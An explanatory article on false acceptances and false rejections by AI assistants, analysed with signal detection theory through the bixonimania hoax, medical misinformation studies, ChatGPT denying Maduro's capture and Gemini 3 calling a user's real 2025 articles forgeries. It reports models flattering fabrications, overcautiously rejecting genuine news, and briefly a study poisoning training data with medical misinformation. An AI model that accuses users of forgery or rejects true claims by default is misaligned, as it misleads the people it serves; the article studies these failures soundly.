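# How skeptical an AI assistant should be of implausible claims: rejecting fabrications without rejecting real discoveries

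## What are the two errors, and why can reducing one increase the other?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from an enormous body of text. Users often bring up things that were not in that text, such as the name of a disease, this morning's news, a laboratory result or a proof. Some of these are made up and others are true but new, and it can be hard to tell which from the conversation alone. An assistant can therefore make two errors: a false acceptance, which is treating a false claim as true, and a false rejection, which is treating a true claim as false or made up.

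AI assistants have made both errors in public. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania, an eye disease that a Swedish research team had invented as a test, as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In January 2026, hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid and it answered "That didn't happen", as CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) recounts. Garcia Cano, Toropin and Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Maduro had arrived in the United States to face criminal charges.

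Making an assistant more skeptical reduces the risk that it accepts fabrications but increases the risk that it rejects real discoveries. An assistant that doubts every unfamiliar disease name will reject the fabricated disease bixonimania, but it will also doubt real diseases it barely knows. The severity of this tradeoff depends on how well the model can tell true claims from false ones, which is separate from how much support it requires before accepting a claim.

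### The four outcomes

A claim is true or false, and the assistant accepts or rejects it. Accepting a claim here means answering as if it were true, whatever goes on inside the model.

| | Assistant accepts | Assistant rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Correct acceptance (a "hit") | False rejection (a "miss") |
| **Claim is false** | False acceptance (a "false alarm") | Correct rejection |

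*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) sorts human readers' judgements into the same categories, for a reason that also applies to AI models. A person may believe a false story because they cannot tell true stories from false ones, in which case they will also reject many true ones. Or they may believe it because they believe nearly everything, in which case they will also accept nearly all the true ones. A test that uses only false stories cannot tell these two people apart, nor can it tell a discerning model from one that rejects everything. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests how models confirm claims about locations, points out that a model that always answers no gets every false item right without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

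Instead of accepting or rejecting a claim, an assistant can abstain by saying that it does not know or cannot confirm it. Counting that answer as a rejection erases the difference between "That didn't happen" and "I have no record of that". Research on dangerous requests has the same problem. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, complain that evaluators often score a clarifying question as a refusal.

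### False, fabricated, unverified, unknown

People use "false", "fabricated", "unverified" and "unknown to me" almost interchangeably when they talk about what a chatbot should believe, but the terms mean different things. A false claim doesn't match the facts, while a fabricated claim is one that someone made up. A claim is unverified if nobody has checked it yet or if the assistant has no access to the check. It is unknown to the assistant if the model didn't learn it, whether or not it is true. For example, Maduro's capture was true and widely reported, but it was unknown to the model that denied it.

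A fabricated thing can be familiar to a model. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) drew test statements from fictional cities, a list of fictional medicines and the invented languages Dothraki and Na'vi. It kept these apart from synthetic statements meant to be new to the models, because many fictional names have probably appeared in training text. A false claim can also be one that the model has no means of judging. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers gave a model 800 false claims about eight events that it did not reliably know, and asked what it was basing each verdict on. For the Paris Olympics, the Baltimore bridge and two other topics, it reported no reliable basis for 55–63% of the claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, which attracts older conspiracy theories, the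 figure was 17%. These are the model's reports about itself, so they deserve some caution, but they suggest that a large share of the false claims were unknown to it.

Every model has a training cutoff, the date its training data ends. CJR reports that the cutoff for the version of ChatGPT that denied the raid on Caracas was September 2024, more than a year before the raid. Web search can give an assistant newer information by fetching current pages and adding their text to what the model reads before answering. But live search takes computing power and time, so companies use automated routing to decide which questions trigger a search. The model answers the rest from its training data alone.

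Users often assume a claim in a question instead of stating it. For example, "What causes bixonimania?" presupposes that bixonimania exists, and an assistant can accept that presupposition just by answering. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested Minerva-7B, a small language model, on 25 falsehoods in several wordings. When the question merely assumed the falsehood, the model corrected 3 of the 25, though it was able to correct falsehoods when asked to.

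Tasks, like questions, can carry presuppositions. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) includes the request "Compare the advantages of Gemini 4.5 over GPT-6.5", which it listed in May 2026 as naming fictional versions. A product launch could make that premise true, and a model trained before the launch could not tell from the names. Having assistants routinely challenge premises is not safe either. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports in its full title that weak checking of presuppositions degrades general question answering.

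### Signal detection

Signal detection theory describes judges who face two kinds of case and sometimes mix them up. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener heard a faint tone or only noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses that range from lie detection to industrial inspection.

When the theory is applied to claims, each claim has some amount of apparent support, which depends on how well it fits what the model learned, how reliable its source looks, and so on. True claims have more support on average, but a real disease with a strange name may have little, and a careful invention may have plenty. The amounts for true and false claims therefore form two overlapping bell curves. The model accepts a claim when its support exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model accept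 more true claims and more false ones, while raising it makes the model accept fewer of both. Stanislaw and Todorov note that hits (true claims accepted) can go up while false alarms (false claims accepted) go down only if the overlap shrinks.

Two numbers describe such a judge. Write H for the share of true claims that the model accepts and F for the share of false claims that it accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

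c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. Ninety per cent lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so z(0.9) = 1.28, and by symmetry z(0.1) = −1.28. Similarly, z(0.6) = 0.25 and z(0.4) = −0.25.

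Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. At zero the judge cannot tell true from false at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the peaks. A negative c means a lenient judge and a positive c a skeptical one. (Some authors drop the minus sign, which reverses the reading, so it is worth checking before comparing studies.)

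Suppose a tester shows a model the names of 100 real diseases and 100 invented ones. The model accepts 90 of the real diseases and 40 of the invented ones. The tester adds a warning to the instructions, such as "some of these diseases may not exist", and runs the test again. This time the model accepts 60 real diseases and 10 invented ones. The last row of the table shows a different outcome that the tester might have hoped for.

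| | Real diseases accepted | Invented diseases accepted | Total errors | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 90 | 40 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| After the warning | 60 | 10 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 1.53 | +0.51 |
| A real gain | 90 | 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 2.56 | 0 |

Before the warning, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53, and after it, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53. The warning moved the threshold by about one standard deviation but did not make the model better at telling real diseases from invented ones. This is indiscriminate skepticism, meaning doubt that rises for true and false claims alike. A tester who had used only the invented names would have seen false acceptances fall from 40 to 10 and reported a large improvement, but would have missed the 30 extra real diseases that the model now rejects.

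The total stays at 50 only because the test has equal numbers of real and invented diseases. If the same model were tested on 950 real diseases and 50 invented ones, it would make 115 errors before the warning and 385 after it. With 50 real diseases and 950 invented ones, the warning would reduce the errors from 385 to 115. Hubeny and colleagues note that people generally have a low threshold, which fits the fact that most of the information they encounter is true. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact effect of such base rates.

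Making the threshold stricter still would quickly increase the number of real diseases the model rejects. To accept no more than 1 invented disease in 100, this model, with its d′ of 1.53, could accept only about 21 of the 100 real ones. A model with a d′ of 2.56 could meet the same limit and still accept about 59.

Separating d′ from c assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, fitted the theory to three small language models answering factual questions, over 168,000 trials, and the widths differed in all 42 conditions. When the widths differ, d′ changes somewhat as the threshold moves, even if the overlap stays the same, so a small difference in d′ between two tests is weak evidence that the overlap differs. Rates of 0 or 1 are also a problem, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common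 remedy is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of claims in that group.

### When the trade-off binds

The trade-off is strict only while the ability to tell true claims from false ones stays fixed, and many interventions barely change that ability. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the wording of the judge's instruction on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent.

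A similar pattern appears in language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 of them the same requests, some safe and some dangerous, under different system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation). Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. The prompts had a much smaller and less consistent effect on how well the models told dangerous requests from safe ones. By d′, a measure of that ability, the models even did slightly worse under prompts like "Answer only when the evidence supports it" (2.25) than under prompts to answer directly (2.46). The study is about refusing requests, so it parallels the disease example but doesn't test it. The three frontier models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, also saw only 28 to 30 requests each.

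One accuracy figure can hide which problem a model has. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested whether models know when to use a software tool. Two models had nearly equal balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but they needed opposite corrections because the first rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the second used it most of the time, often wrongly. When the researchers shifted only the threshold of four overcautious models, accuracy on their own test rose by one to five points. When they trained the same models on correct answers, the models got better at telling when the tool was needed and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement did not carry over reliably to other tests.

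So adding knowledge is not the only way to change discrimination. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' answers with what a simple classifier can read off their internal activity. For negated statements, the classifier could recover the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several models fresh from their initial training did not use that information in their answers. The later training that turns a model into an assistant fixed this. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the same kind of training made the answers worse on average.

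Looking things up is the most direct way to distinguish true claims from false ones. Two days after the raid on Caracas, CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. But search helps only to the extent that the results for true and false claims differ, and bixonimania's inventors had put blog posts and sham papers online.

### Two aims

A model's ability to tell true claims from false ones is fixed at any given moment, so someone must still set the threshold for accepting a claim, based on which error is worse. In "The Will to Believe" (1896), the American philosopher and psychologist William James wrote, "We must know the truth; and we must avoid error," and insisted that these are two separate laws. A person who cares only about avoiding error can do so completely by believing nothing. Rejecting a falsehood also does not necessarily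 reveal the truth. For example, a user with sore eyes who learns that bixonimania does not exist still does not know what is wrong with their eyes.

James was answering the mathematician William Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. To James, this sounded like a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets hurt. He still favoured suspending judgement and continuing to weigh the reasons when nothing forces a decision, which he thought was almost always the case in science. His argument is about choices that cannot wait. In those cases, holding back is also a risk, because the claim may be true and the person loses whatever believing it would have brought.

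James claimed the right to choose which risk to run when the stake was his own. But an assistant's threshold sets the risk for the person asking, who usually can't see what that threshold is.

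## Why do AI models accept invented claims?

AI models can encounter invented claims in a user's prompt or on web pages, which they read during training or through a live search. The bixonimania hoax planted its claim on the web, while two large studies from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York put false claims directly into the prompt. In all three cases, models often accepted claims they should have questioned, but none of the three tested how the same models treat equally unfamiliar true claims.

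### The bixonimania hoax

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, teaches students how language models work. Much of the text used to train these models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Few of her students knew where the training text came from, so she invented a disease to trace from the web into chatbots' answers, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She expected the systems to give weight to universities and named researchers, so she made up both.

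Her team first used the name on the blogging site Medium in March 2024. Two papers followed on Preprints.org, a server where researchers post studies before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) went online on 26 April, and *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 6 May. The listed authors do not exist. According to Smithsonian magazine, the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates to "lying loser", and at least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

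The May paper, *Bixonimania*, reports a four-week trial in which people kept a blue lamp on at home for up to 12 hours a day. It calls the participants "made-up individuals". The lamp is supposed to be blue, but its wavelengths run from 500 to 700 nanometres, roughly green to red. Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to sort skin into six types, numbered I to VI, but the worst affected patients in the paper have types Q and Z. The paper lists its funder as "the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before anyone had invented the word.

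Spotting some of these clues takes a little knowledge of dermatology or physics, but any reader can understand "made-up individuals". Most of the clues are in the body of the paper, though. Apart from skin types Q and Z, the abstract looks fairly ordinary, with a control group, objective measurements and a p-value below 0.001. A chatbot that fetched only the abstract would have seen far fewer clues. That might explain some of the answers, but the accounts of the hoax do not establish which passages any chatbot read.

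Other chatbots besides Copilot also described the disease as real. Google's Gemini called it "a condition caused by excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named bixonimania, and others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, a chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

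The timing suggests that live search played a part. Copilot answered in April 2024, at most four days after the first preprint appeared on 26 April and possibly before it. Training a large model takes months, so Copilot is unlikely to have learned the word that way. It more likely fetched the team's blog posts or elaborated on the word in the question. Gemini mentioned blue light, which nobody could guess from the name, so unless the user brought it up, Gemini probably retrieved some of the planted text. Osmanovic Thunström puts more weight on training data. She may be right about later answers, since ChatGPT was still suggesting the disease in 2025.

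Human experts made the same mistake. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes, at a hospital in India. Its discussion section described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the hoax as the source. The claim fitted the paper's own data, in which patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time and those with mild ones averaged 3.1 hours. The peer-reviewed journal Cureus published the paper in November 2024 and retracted it in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made chatbots treat the disease as better established. That is plausible, but she did not compare their answers from before and after the citation.

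Preprints.org left the two papers up for almost two years and withdrew them on 10 April 2026 for "fabricated and non-authentic content". After the press reported the hoax, several chatbots began to give correct answers. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page that identifies it as a fake, so a chatbot that looks up the name can find the explanation. This fixes the problem for bixonimania, but it isn't evidence that models have become better at spotting invented diseases that nobody has exposed yet.

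The hoax also doesn't show how the same chatbots would have treated a real disease with an equally thin record. A newly described condition can start out much as bixonimania did, with a preprint or two and a few mentions online. The published accounts don't describe a matched control, such as asking the chatbots in the same way about a real but obscure eye disease. A chatbot that rejected bixonimania because it had only two preprints would also have rejected a real disease with the same record. To get both right, it would have had to notice what was wrong in the bixonimania papers.

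### One made-up term in a medical case

The first Mount Sinai study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. Doctors wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one fabricated detail, and the researchers gave them to six models. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a sign called "cardiac spiral sign". In a second round, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers added to the prompt a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate.

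The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong, or didn't mention it. The last criterion is generous, because a doctor who orders "serum neurostatin" and receives a sensible summary that omits it may never learn that the test doesn't exist.

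GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, did best of the six but still accepted the fabrication in about half of the cases. Distilled-DeepSeek did worst, accepting it in more than 80%. In a similar later test, some of the same researchers found that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning and much better with one (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*).

| | Fabrications accepted, no warning | Fabrications accepted, with warning |
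|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 (later test) | 65% | 7.67% |

These are large effects for a one-sentence instruction, and the Mount Sinai team presents them as good news. But every case contained a fabrication, so we can't tell from the results whether the model became better at telling real claims from invented ones or only more skeptical of all claims.

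Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much this could matter. Nobody measured how often GPT-5 accepts real but unfamiliar medical terms without a warning, so this estimate assumes 90%. The drop from 65% to 7.67% corresponds to a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations in the threshold for accepting a term. If the warning only moved that threshold, GPT-5 would then accept only about 30% of the real terms. The same calculation gives about 68% for GPT-4o. If the warning instead made the models check each term more carefully, they might still accept close to 90%. The difference would matter a great deal to a doctor asking about a rare disease, but the study doesn't show which effect the warning had.

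The obvious remedy is to add real terms that are as obscure as the invented ones, which would also make the task more realistic. According to the study, a false detail can come from a typing error, an old mistake copied forward in a patient's record, or a misheard symptom. In such cases the strange term is often a garbled version of a real one, and the most useful reply is to ask what the doctor meant. In the study, that reply gets the same score as ignoring the term.

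A count of accepted fabrications also treats them all as equally serious, even though a fabricated treatment protocol can change a patient's care and a fabricated citation mostly wastes someone's time. To account for this, Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist, and sorted the resulting errors by what a clinician might do because of them.

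OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the exact rates are out of date. But any test that used only invented terms would have the same design problem, even with a newer model.

### Hospital notes and health myths

The second Mount Sinai study, published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, mostly concerned bad advice about real conditions. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes three kinds of material: real hospital discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added to each, common health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios that doctors had written and checked. In one altered summary, the advice for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus was to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted it.

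Rejecting the cold milk advice is a different task from recognising that a blood test called "serum neurostatin" doesn't exist. A model has probably read a good deal about bleeding from the oesophagus, so if it accepts the advice, it has probably failed to use what it knows. Nothing it has read contradicts serum neurostatin. Its only clue is that it has never seen the term, and the same would be true of a real blood test introduced after its training cutoff.

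HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that the study tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine leading models and over a million prompts. How often the models accepted misinformation depended heavily on its source. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that discharge notes misled the models more often than social media did. Particle News' *Lancet study finds popular chatbots endorse harmful medical myths when phrased clinically* puts the rates at about 46% for clinical material and 9% for casual material.

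Some of the gap between 46% and 9% could come from the models' familiarity with the claims, because the researchers used different claims in the two formats. They invented the recommendations in the discharge notes, while the Reddit myths were already in circulation. People have spent years debunking popular health myths online, so a model trained on those debunkings can reject a myth in any format, but it has no such help with a recommendation that a researcher made up last year. The comparison cannot separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of format. It therefore does not establish that the same falsehood becomes five times as persuasive when someone writes it up as a hospital note, which is how Particle News describes the result.

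*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* also tested the effect of wording alone by presenting each claim once in neutral language and in ten other versions, each built around a common logical fallacy. An appeal to authority, such as saying that a senior doctor endorses the advice, made the models more likely to accept the claim. Most of the other fallacies made them less likely to.

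So the models do respond to cues of authority. They also seem to treat some kinds of bad argument as a warning sign, perhaps because misinformation in their training text often came with bad arguments. This helps when the claim is false, but people also argue badly for things that are true. A frightened patient may describe a real drug reaction in emotional language and add that everyone in an online group has had it too. If emotional or fallacious wording makes a model more doubtful, it will doubt this patient as well. We can't tell from the study whether that happens, because every prompt contained misinformation.

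The same gap weakens the researchers' main conclusion. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said in Mount Sinai's announcement that the wording of a claim matters more to these models than its correctness. Showing this would require varying both the wording and the truth of the claims and comparing the effects, but the study varied only the wording. Had it included correct recommendations in discharge notes, the models might have accepted 95% of them, in which case correctness would matter a great deal even though the models accepted 46% of the false ones.

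Larger models tended to accept less misinformation, with some exceptions. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, GPT-4o was the least susceptible, and models with extra medical training did worse than general-purpose ones. Medical training may help a model recognise bad medical advice, but it may also teach the model that text in the style of a clinical note is usually right. The study did not test this explanation.

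### Presuppositions, planted text and rewards

Wording and authority explain only part of these results. In the first Mount Sinai study, the cases presented invented terms such as serum neurostatin as established facts about the patient, and the models had to interpret them, not say whether they existed. The effect of the warning suggests that this presupposition matters, because the warning added no medical knowledge and the models could only draw on what they already had. Minerva-7B's tendency not to correct false assumptions in questions also suggests this. A direct test would give the same models the same invented terms in both forms, once inside a case and once in a plain question about whether the thing exists. The Mount Sinai researchers did not include the plain question.

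The tests did rule out one other explanation, that models accept fabrications by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. If chance were the cause, lowering the temperature should have helped, but it made no real difference. Going along with the made-up term seems to be what the models would usually do.

Fabricated text in training data is a separate cause. Alber and colleagues, whose study NYU Langone summarises, replaced as little as 0.001% of language models' training data with medical misinformation. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers then rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed. The experiment shows that a small share of planted text can change what a model tells people about medicine.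 But 0.001% of a very large training set is still a lot of text, so the experiment does not show that two blog posts and two preprints were enough to do this for bixonimania.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of known medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Nearly one in five of its objections was therefore wrong, a kind of error that research in this field rarely reports. Such a filter is also likely to handle new discoveries poorly, because they are not in the database yet.

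The remaining explanation is that training rewards models for answering. In the last stages of training, developers typically have people or other models compare answers, then adjust the model towards the ones that score well. If the judges prefer a confident paragraph about serum neurostatin to "I don't know that test", the model will learn to write the paragraph. None of the experiments described here changed how a model was rewarded, so this explanation of their results is conjecture. GPT-5's results are at least compatible with it. A one-line instruction stopped the model from accepting invented claims in most of the cases where it otherwise would have, so it was able to avoid accepting them but did not do so by default.

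Another, more innocent reason is that almost every medical term in a real patient's record refers to something real, and most of the advice in a real discharge note is sound. A model that has learned this will accept the occasional fabrication but be right most of the time. Suppose that one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and that a model flags 54% of the wrong ones (the share that the models in the second study did not accept) and 10% of the correct ones. In 1,000 recommendations, it would catch about 5 of the 10 errors and flag 99 correct recommendations. The share of correct recommendations that a model flags therefore matters a great deal in practice, but neither Mount Sinai study measured it.

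## Why do AI models reject true claims?

Many of the known false rejections concern recent events. People use a model for months or years after its training cutoff, and some of what they tell it is true and surprising. If the model treats having no record of an event as proof that it didn't happen, it will reject the news and may then reject the evidence for it too.

### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, Wired's executive editor, Brian Barrett, asked several chatbots about the American raid on Caracas. ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity got it wrong, while Claude and Google did not, according to the AI critic Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. ChatGPT denied the raid and said the "confusion" might have come from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity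 attributed the story to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was true but did not answer a question about January 2026.

Both chatbots took it for granted that the raid had not happened and explained why someone might think it had. A chatbot that explains what causes bixonimania makes the same mistake by taking it for granted that a made-up disease is real.

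Marcus blames the technology, which he says is inevitably stuck at the time of its training, while CJR blames the decision about when to search. ChatGPT answered CJR's own question correctly two days after the denial, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained it in that time, so the training cutoff alone cannot explain the denial. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it. CJR calls such failures a product defect because the companies advertise live search.

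The correct answer two days later is weaker evidence than CJR suggests, because when Marcus tried ChatGPT within hours of the news, OpenAI had apparently already patched this particular error. Any patch was incomplete, though. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), published on the day of CJR's test, reports that ChatGPT drew on news articles about the capture but presented them as speculative. It later called the event fictitious and stated that Donald Trump was not the sitting president. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture. ChatGPT had the reports and still discounted them, so a failure to search can't be the whole explanation.

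### What a missing record shows

A model that denies the raid because it has no record of it is, in effect, relying on this argument:

1. If the United States had captured Maduro, the model would have a record of it.
2. The model has no record of it.
3. So the United States has not captured Maduro.

The logic is valid, and the first premise is usually true for events well before the cutoff but false for events after it.

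The likelihood ratio quantifies this. It is the probability that the record would be missing if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would be missing if the claim is false. The figures below are invented for illustration, on the assumption that a model never has a record of something that did not happen.

| Claimed event | Chance of no record if it happened | Chance of no record if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
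|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of a president, two years before the cutoff | 0.1% | 100% | 0.001 |
| Capture of a president, a week before the cutoff | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Capture of a president, after the cutoff | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| A village council vote, two years before the cutoff | 95% | 100% | 0.95 |

The missing record divides the odds that the claim is true by about a thousand in the first row and leaves them unchanged in the third. The last row shows that an event's prominence matters as well as its date, since a model would probably have no record of a minor event even if it happened long before the cutoff.

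To apply this reasoning, a model needs to know roughly what the date is. A reply to *Time craziness from the past*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, explains that the model has no internal clock. Unless the developer supplies the date in the system prompt, the model may answer as if the present were the end of its training data. Every event then looks as if it should be on record, so the first premise seems true.

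Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change a claim's probability. Foreign armies rarely capture presidents, so a model could reasonably doubt the raid that captured Maduro at first, but it had no grounds to deny it outright. Rarity may also explain why models find some news harder to accept. In April 2026, the blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* described a conversation in which ChatGPT eventually accepted that Sanae Takaichi had become Japan's prime minister but not that Maduro had fallen. A new prime minister is a more ordinary event than a raid on a presidential residence. This is only one user's account, though.

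### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and could not convince it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024. According to Karpathy's account in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, he showed Gemini articles and images from 2025, and it accused him of making them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were fake and listed the "dead giveaways". When he gave it results from Google's image search, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

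Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini looked up the date and agreed that he was right.

Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to the year being 2025 and a 99% probability to the user playing a trick. Three independent articles, each ten times as likely to appear in a real 2025 as in a trick, raise the 1% to about 91%. But if the model assumes that a trickster could forge anything, and so treats each article as equally likely under either explanation, a hundred articles leave the probability at 1%. A model can do even worse by treating a large amount of evidence as a sign of an elaborate trick, so that each new article lowers the probability.

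Gemini's suspicion was somewhat reasonable, because every item came through Karpathy, and a person able to forge one article could have forged all of them. Search helped because its results did not come from him. The "dead giveaways" are harder to defend. Gemini found them in genuine pages, so they were not evidence that a page was fake.

The larger error was starting from the assumption that a date after the training cutoff was unlikely. Companies release models months after the training data ends, and people keep using them long after release, so the current date is usually later than the cutoff. When a user mentions that it is 2025, by far the most likely explanation is that the user is right.

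Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, so his exchange may not represent the released product, but users have reported similar behavior in other versions. *Time craziness from the past* describes sending Gemini 2.5 a phone screenshot showing the date in March 2025, which the model called "hypothetical". After Gemini 3's release, another user reported that the model often doubted the date during coding work and sometimes doubted its own search results too, so turning on search is not always enough.

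### How often models reject real news

Anecdotes show that chatbots sometimes reject true claims, but not how often, and most audits aren't designed to measure the rate. In a test described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them, but a chatbot that denied everything would also have done well. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact counted 39 major chatbot errors in five months of 2026, and only a few were false rejections. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. But Full Fact started from claims it was debunking, so this small number doesn't mean that false rejections are rare.

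Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, come closer to measuring how often models reject true claims. They used news from 2026, after checking that the models knew nothing of the period. They assembled 195 sets of five news passages, one fabricated and four genuine, then showed four models each passage on its own, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected the most genuine passages (68%), followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash (53%), GPT-5.6 (42%) and GLM-5.3 Flash (20%).

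Zhang and Stadie's figures suggest that the models had a fair ability to tell fabricated articles from genuine news but applied a very skeptical threshold, although Zhang and Stadie conclude that the models cannot tell them apart. Overall, the models accepted 54% of the genuine passages and 2% of the fabricated ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about +1.0. When told that exactly one passage in each set was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. Another language model wrote the fabricated articles, however, so some of this ability may have come from recognising its style rather than judging whether the articles were true.

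Asking whether a story was fake probably made the models more suspicious. When Zhang and Stadie instead asked for a forecast based on the passages, the models' written reasoning questioned the invented event in only 4–6% of cases. A model that is far too skeptical when asked whether a story is fake can therefore be far too trusting when asked what follows from it. The 46% figure does not estimate how often chatbots deny real news in ordinary conversation.

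Models also reject real news from well within their training period. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) gave four models 1,800 real articles from a collection published by 2020. GPT-5.2 called 12% of the hard news and 21% of the entertainment news fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 7% and 18%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors. Many of DeepSeek's rejections were close calls. When Lai reran the test, its verdict changed on 94 of the 249 articles it had wrongly rejected.

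Lai also examined the reasons given for 85 of the wrong rejections. In 35 of them, the model treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify and called the article fake. But being unable to verify a celebrity's divorce is not a reason to conclude that it did not happen.

### Longer accounts, more rejections

A model that checks another model's work can also make the mistake of treating "not verified" as "false". In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the checking model, or overseer, is more likely to reject an assistant's answer when given a more detailed account of how the assistant reached it.

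The researchers wrote 19 tasks using real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The overseer sees four candidates, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation, which is either correct or breaks exactly one requirement. When the recommendation is wrong, one of the excerpts always reveals the problem.

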